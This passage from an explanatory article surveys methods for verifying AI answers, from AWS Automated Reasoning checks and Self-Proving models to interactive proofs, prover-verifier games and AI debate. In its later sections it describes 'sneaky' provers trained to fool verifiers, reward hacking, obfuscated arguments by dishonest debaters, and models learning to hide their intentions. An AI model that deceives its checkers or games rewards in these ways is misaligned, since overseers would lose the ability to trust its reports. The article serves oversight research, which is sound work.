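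| Full-time employee's service | tenureMonths | Rule as written | With the reverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 18 | Valid | Valid |
| 12 months and 20 days | 12 | Satisfiable | Invalid |
| 3 months | 3 | Satisfiable | Invalid |

"Satisfiable" means the rules allow the answer to be either true or false. Most readers would understand the handbook to exclude an employee with three months' service, but the logical rule specifies only who is eligible, not who isn't. Adding the reverse rule fixes this, but it also makes the system reject a correct answer to the employee with 12 months and 20 days. Changing "greater than 12" to "at least 12" would fix the second problem.

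The handbook also may not say whether unpaid breaks count towards the year, or whether the employee must complete the year before asking for leave or before the leave starts. The solver can't settle these questions, so someone at the company has to decide what the rule means.

AWS tries to detect ambiguity by comparing translations from different models. If too few agree, the system reports the answer as ambiguous and shows the conflicting translations. This works when the models translate a sentence differently, but not when they all make the same mistake. Following the variable's description, all of them would probably give the employee with 12 months and 20 days a value of 12.

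Concrete cases expose such errors better. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, a model generates specific examples and a solver checks the formal version against them. AWS can also generate scenarios from a policy for a person to mark as possible or impossible. An employee in the thirteenth month of service would be a good scenario to include, because a manager can say what should happen without reading any logic. Since June 2026, customers have been able to have the system revise a policy until it passes their tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

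### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the product. Its launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't define accuracy or name a test set, and "up to" suggests 99% was the best result, not a typical one.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, November 2025) reports more than 99% soundness, meaning that its system very rarely calls an invalid answer valid. This is the most important error to avoid, but the figure doesn't show how many right answers the system can confirm. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A checker approves 90 of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, and calls the rest ambiguous. The checker has stopped 99% of the wrong answers, and about 99% of the answers it approved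 are right, but it has confirmed only a tenth of the right ones.

AWS calls the descriptions of the variables the most important factor in translation accuracy, so results will also differ between customers. Both figures come from Amazon, and independent tests are hard to find. *VERAFI* (2025) turns documents into rules for a financial agent by the same method, but it puts the rules in the agent's instructions instead of checking finished answers against them, so it doesn't test the checker.

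### Claims that resist translation

Some claims are hard to translate because the formal language has no term for what they mention. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates written requirements into a logic of events over time, found that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to translating driving law. The original sentences can also be unclear. The NeuroSTAR researchers removed 48% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. Wang and colleagues expect geometry and combinatorics to be harder to translate than algebra, because someone must first decide how to represent a diagram or a counting problem.

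AWS's system does not check claims that no variable covers. In an example from the documentation, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the system may label this valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, but the chatbot's developer has to act on that warning.

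Everyday arguments also leave premises unstated. "The street is wet, so it rained" needs the premise that only rain would have made the street wet, which is false if a street cleaner has just passed. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's reasoning into logic and identifies premises in the process. A solver can then check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true.

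Arguments that weigh evidence are harder still to translate. A doctor may conclude that a drug probably works because one small trial found a benefit and two others pointed the same way. The evidence doesn't guarantee this conclusion, so a formal version would need probabilities, and people would then disagree mostly about which numbers to use.

Vague words are easy to translate into logic, but the translator has to make the judgement they call for. If a contract requires "reasonable notice", a developer can create a true-or-false variable called noticeIsReasonable. The solver will apply its value correctly, but a model first has to classify two days' notice as reasonable or unreasonable.

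## Models trained to prove their answers to a weaker checker

A model can avoid the translation step if it learns to supply a certificate in a form that a fixed checker can already process. For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both, is 53. Two divisions confirm that 53 is a common divisor, because 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53, but they don't show that it is the largest one.

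The equation 212 − 159 = 53 shows that 212 and 159 have no common divisor larger than 53, because any number that divides both also divides their difference.

For most pairs, one subtraction is not enough. The model has to find two whole numbers, called Bézout coefficients, whose products with the original numbers add up to the greatest common divisor. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, the coefficients −11 and 13 work, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. Such coefficients always exist for the greatest common divisor and never for a smaller common divisor. If a model claimed that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 was 1, the two divisions would succeed, but no coefficients would work, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

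### Self-Proving models

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to do this for numbers up to 10,000. They call a model Self-Proving if, on questions drawn from a given source, it is likely to give an answer and convince a fixed, hand-written checker that the answer is right. The checker must be sound against every prover, even one with access to the checker's code and unlimited computing power. If the model convinces the checker on a share β of questions, and the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is right on at least β − s of the questions. For the common-divisor checker, s is zero.

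The researchers tried two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates recorded proofs that the checker has accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs, and training makes it more likely to write proofs like the ones that pass. The second method doesn't need recorded proofs, but a model whose proofs never pass learns nothing, so people usually start with some transcript learning (Zhao and Kang, 2026, *Lecture 13*).

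| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding common divisors. They helped far more than verifier feedback. Training with verifier feedback took over a month on one graphics processor, while each training run with the steps took about 75 minutes. The models also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned more than how to carry out the steps they were given.

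The model trained only on answers has the best average score, with about 998 of 1,000 questions right, but a user can't tell which two are wrong. The model in the last row gets about 986 right and proves 960 of those. The checker rejects its other 40 answers, of which about 26 are right and 14 wrong. A user who keeps only accepted answers has fewer, but they are all right. This stays true if the user starts asking unusual questions, although the model may prove fewer of its answers.

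Training against this checker also can't produce the kind of reward hacking that faulty tests allow. No wrong answer has a valid proof, so a model can raise its pass rate only by proving more right answers. In the formula for accepted answers, f is zero both before and after training.

The task is a toy problem, because ordinary software quickly finds common divisors and their coefficients. Zhao and Kang suggest that a trained model could need less computation than such software on harder problems, since the model only has to handle typical questions while the software has to handle the worst ones. So far each task needs its own model and a checker that somebody has to design. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning succeeds given enough examples, but the proof assumes a simpler problem than training real neural networks.

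They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers now use widely to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. But many of those rewards come from comparing a final answer with a known one. A model trained that way may answer new questions well without producing a certificate that its answers are correct.

### Questioning a prover at random

Bézout coefficients fit in a single message, but for some claims nobody knows a certificate short enough to check. One example is a claim about how many settings of 50 switches turn on a lamp, since there are more than a million billion settings to count. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a weak checker can test such a claim by asking the prover randomly chosen questions, a method they called an *interactive proof*.

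The *sum-check protocol* is the standard method for sums of this kind. A lamp with two switches, x and y, is enough to show the idea. Each switch is 0 or 1, and the lamp is on if at least one of them is 1. The polynomial

g(x, y) = x + y − xy

equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The number of settings that turn on the lamp is therefore the sum of g over all four settings, which is 3. The table follows an honest prover that claims 3 and a dishonest one that claims 4.

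| Step | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the resulting formula in x | x + 1 | 2x + 1 |
| Checker adds the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Checker picks x = 5 at random and puts it in the formula | 6 | 11 |
| Prover sends a formula for g(5, y) | 5 − 4y | 10 − 9y |
| Checker adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
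| Checker picks y = 3 at random and puts it in the formula | −7 | −17 |
| Checker works out g(5, 3) for itself | −7, accept | −7, reject |

The dishonest prover can't send the true formula, x + 1, because its values add up to 3 instead of 4. It has to send a different straight line, and two different lines cross at most once. Unless the checker happens to pick the crossing point, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. In the last step the checker calculates g directly, so the prover can't lie about its value.

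If the checker picks each number from a million possibilities, a false claim passes at most two times in a million. With 50 switches and an equally simple polynomial, the checker needs 50 rounds, and a false claim passes at most 50 times in a million. More complicated polynomials give curves that can cross a few more times, which slightly raises the chance that a false claim passes. The prover must not know the random numbers in advance, because if it knew that x would be 5, it could send a false line that crosses the true one there.

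*State of the Art Report* (2023) describes Adi Shamir's 1992 result that an interactive proof exists for every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. The checker runs quickly, but the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later constructed "doubly-efficient" proofs, which also keep the prover's work practical, for computations that split into many parallel parts. The checker in these proofs takes little longer than reading the input.

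These results assume that someone has stated the problem exactly, as a computation that software can turn into polynomials. Even rounding causes trouble, because the checker tests whether two numbers are equal. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) studies computations with rounding, which matter here because neural networks normally use rounded numbers.

Human judgement is a much bigger obstacle. In the last step of the example, the checker needs the value of g at x = 5 and y = 3, although no switch has a setting 5. A polynomial has a value there, but a lawyer judging whether a clause is fair has no verdict to give at "setting 5". Shamir's theorem doesn't hold in general when a computation relies on answers from a source that the checker can consult but not inspect.

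### A trained model as the checker

One response is to train the checker as well. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. The prover, a large model from the GPT-4 family, wrote solutions in ordinary prose. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to score how likely each solution was to be correct.

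The prover earned a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included the latest solutions, so it learned from the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new sneaky models against them for up to 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training computation were fooled only in the first round, while those with a thousandth could still be fooled until the fifth. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made the training unstable. One as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover of the same size can predict its mistakes.

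The researchers also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. They gave human judges 45 seconds per solution. When they trained a prover only to get right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the judges became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved substantially more problems than that model. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

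The trained verifier doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is right. Certain attacks on it failed within a certain number of steps, but nobody has proved that it rejects every wrong solution. The paper proves that an ideal version of the game leads to a sound verifier, but the proof assumes that the prover can be any function at all, and no language model can represent every function. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, and they could train it until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. The same reward would be harmless with the common-divisor checker.

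The method also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it on only one fairly easy set. They suggested reducing the tax by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea by keeping the solver fixed and training a "translator" to produce a checkable version of its solution with the same final answer. If the solver is wrong, the translator should not correct it, and the verifier should reject the result. This puts no pressure on the solver's own reasoning, which is an advantage because OpenAI found that such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions.

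People are imperfect checkers too, and a judge with 45 seconds per solution does not carry out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that does.

### Debates that rest on human judgement

Debate deals with human judgement by adding a second prover. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that two debaters with unlimited computing power can convince a weak judge of the right answer to any PSPACE problem. Unlike Shamir's theorem, theirs still holds when the computation relies on human answers. They also ran a small experiment, which Zhao and Kang summarise, in which a judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

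Real models have limited computing power, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which an honest debater can win with a practical amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

Their motivating example is a long legal contract. Suppose one model writes an argument defending a contract in 10,000 small steps, each of which a person could judge. The other model points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. The critic wins if it finds a wrong step, which it can't do if every step is right. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. A version of the theorem covers judges whose answers vary, and the researchers checked it in Lean.

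People take part only in training. In use, the finished system accepts the first model's answer unless the second model finds a flaw. The theorem also assumes that the honest debater can write out its whole argument in steps that people could confirm by careful analysis. A model that recognises a good contract but cannot explain why it is good would not meet this condition.

### Flaws that neither side can find

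Writing out 10,000 steps is a lot of work when most of them never matter. In a *recursive* debate, the first model instead divides its claim into a few smaller ones, and the second picks one to dispute. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. But a dishonest model can divide an easy question into hard ones.

Suppose the first model claims that RSA-896 is prime. Both models can run a fast test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The first model divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the second model can't tell which without the huge computation needed to factor the number. So it guesses, and the first model divides the chosen range into ten again. After five rounds, the second model has one chance in 100,000 of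 still being in the right range. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had come up in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second model's task from finding the false claim to estimating how likely each claim is to be true. The first model, the prover, then picks a claim and labels its estimate too high or too low. If the prover gets the direction right, its reward grows with the size of the estimate's error.

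In the RSA example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, and the estimate for that claim is only 10 percentage points too low. In the next round the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

The theorem shows that an honest estimator can do well on average against any dishonest prover, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation. But an honest prover wins only if it has the correct answers to its smaller claims and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in those claims rarely change the conclusion. The protocol rejects arguments that are correct but unstable, giving up completeness to keep soundness.

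The paper measures stability with a number ρ. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of 100 deductions that must all be right, ρ is 100. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each stage, so it suits an argument from many studies much better than a mathematical proof.

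The bound on the estimator's computation also rises steeply with the number of claims at each stage. For q claims, it includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Practical debates would therefore have to divide each claim into very few parts.

The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors. There is still little evidence from practice, since Guan and Hou's unsuccessful experiment with a similar method used only very small models.

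Debate can also expose sensitive information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that debaters may disclose it while staying honest and following the rules. Cryptographers can often prove a claim without revealing the evidence for it, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves, in an idealised setting, that oversight methods that work with any black-box judge can't offer that protection. The result covers debates with an efficient honest opponent.

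### One prover and spot checks

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, say these assumptions may be unrealistic and look for proofs that need only one model. A general method is impossible because, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have shown, if a result depends on every one of many human judgements, the checker has to verify them all.

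Chen and colleagues therefore study *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgements change. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 judgements and would survive changes to any 1% of them. The prover predicts what people would say and sends a short checksum of all its predictions, so it can't alter them later. If more than 1% are wrong, asking people about 500 chosen at random will expose at least one mistake more than 99% of the time. If no more than 1% are wrong, the result is still right. The full protocol also uses interactive proofs to confirm that the prover used the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

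This works well for a survey of evidence but badly for a contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. The researchers suggest making a task robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against one careless judge but not against one bad clause, because a dishonest prover would only have to lie about the few answers that concern that clause, and a random sample would probably miss them. A critic that reads the whole contract has a better chance of finding the bad clause.

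Their other method covers computations that consult a database, such as a copy of the web. Software can extend any database into a polynomial that also has values between the entries. The last step of sum-check requires this polynomial, and the checker needs to look up only one of its values. But that value generally depends on every entry, so someone the user trusts has to calculate it. Nobody knows how to construct such a polynomial for a lawyer's judgement.
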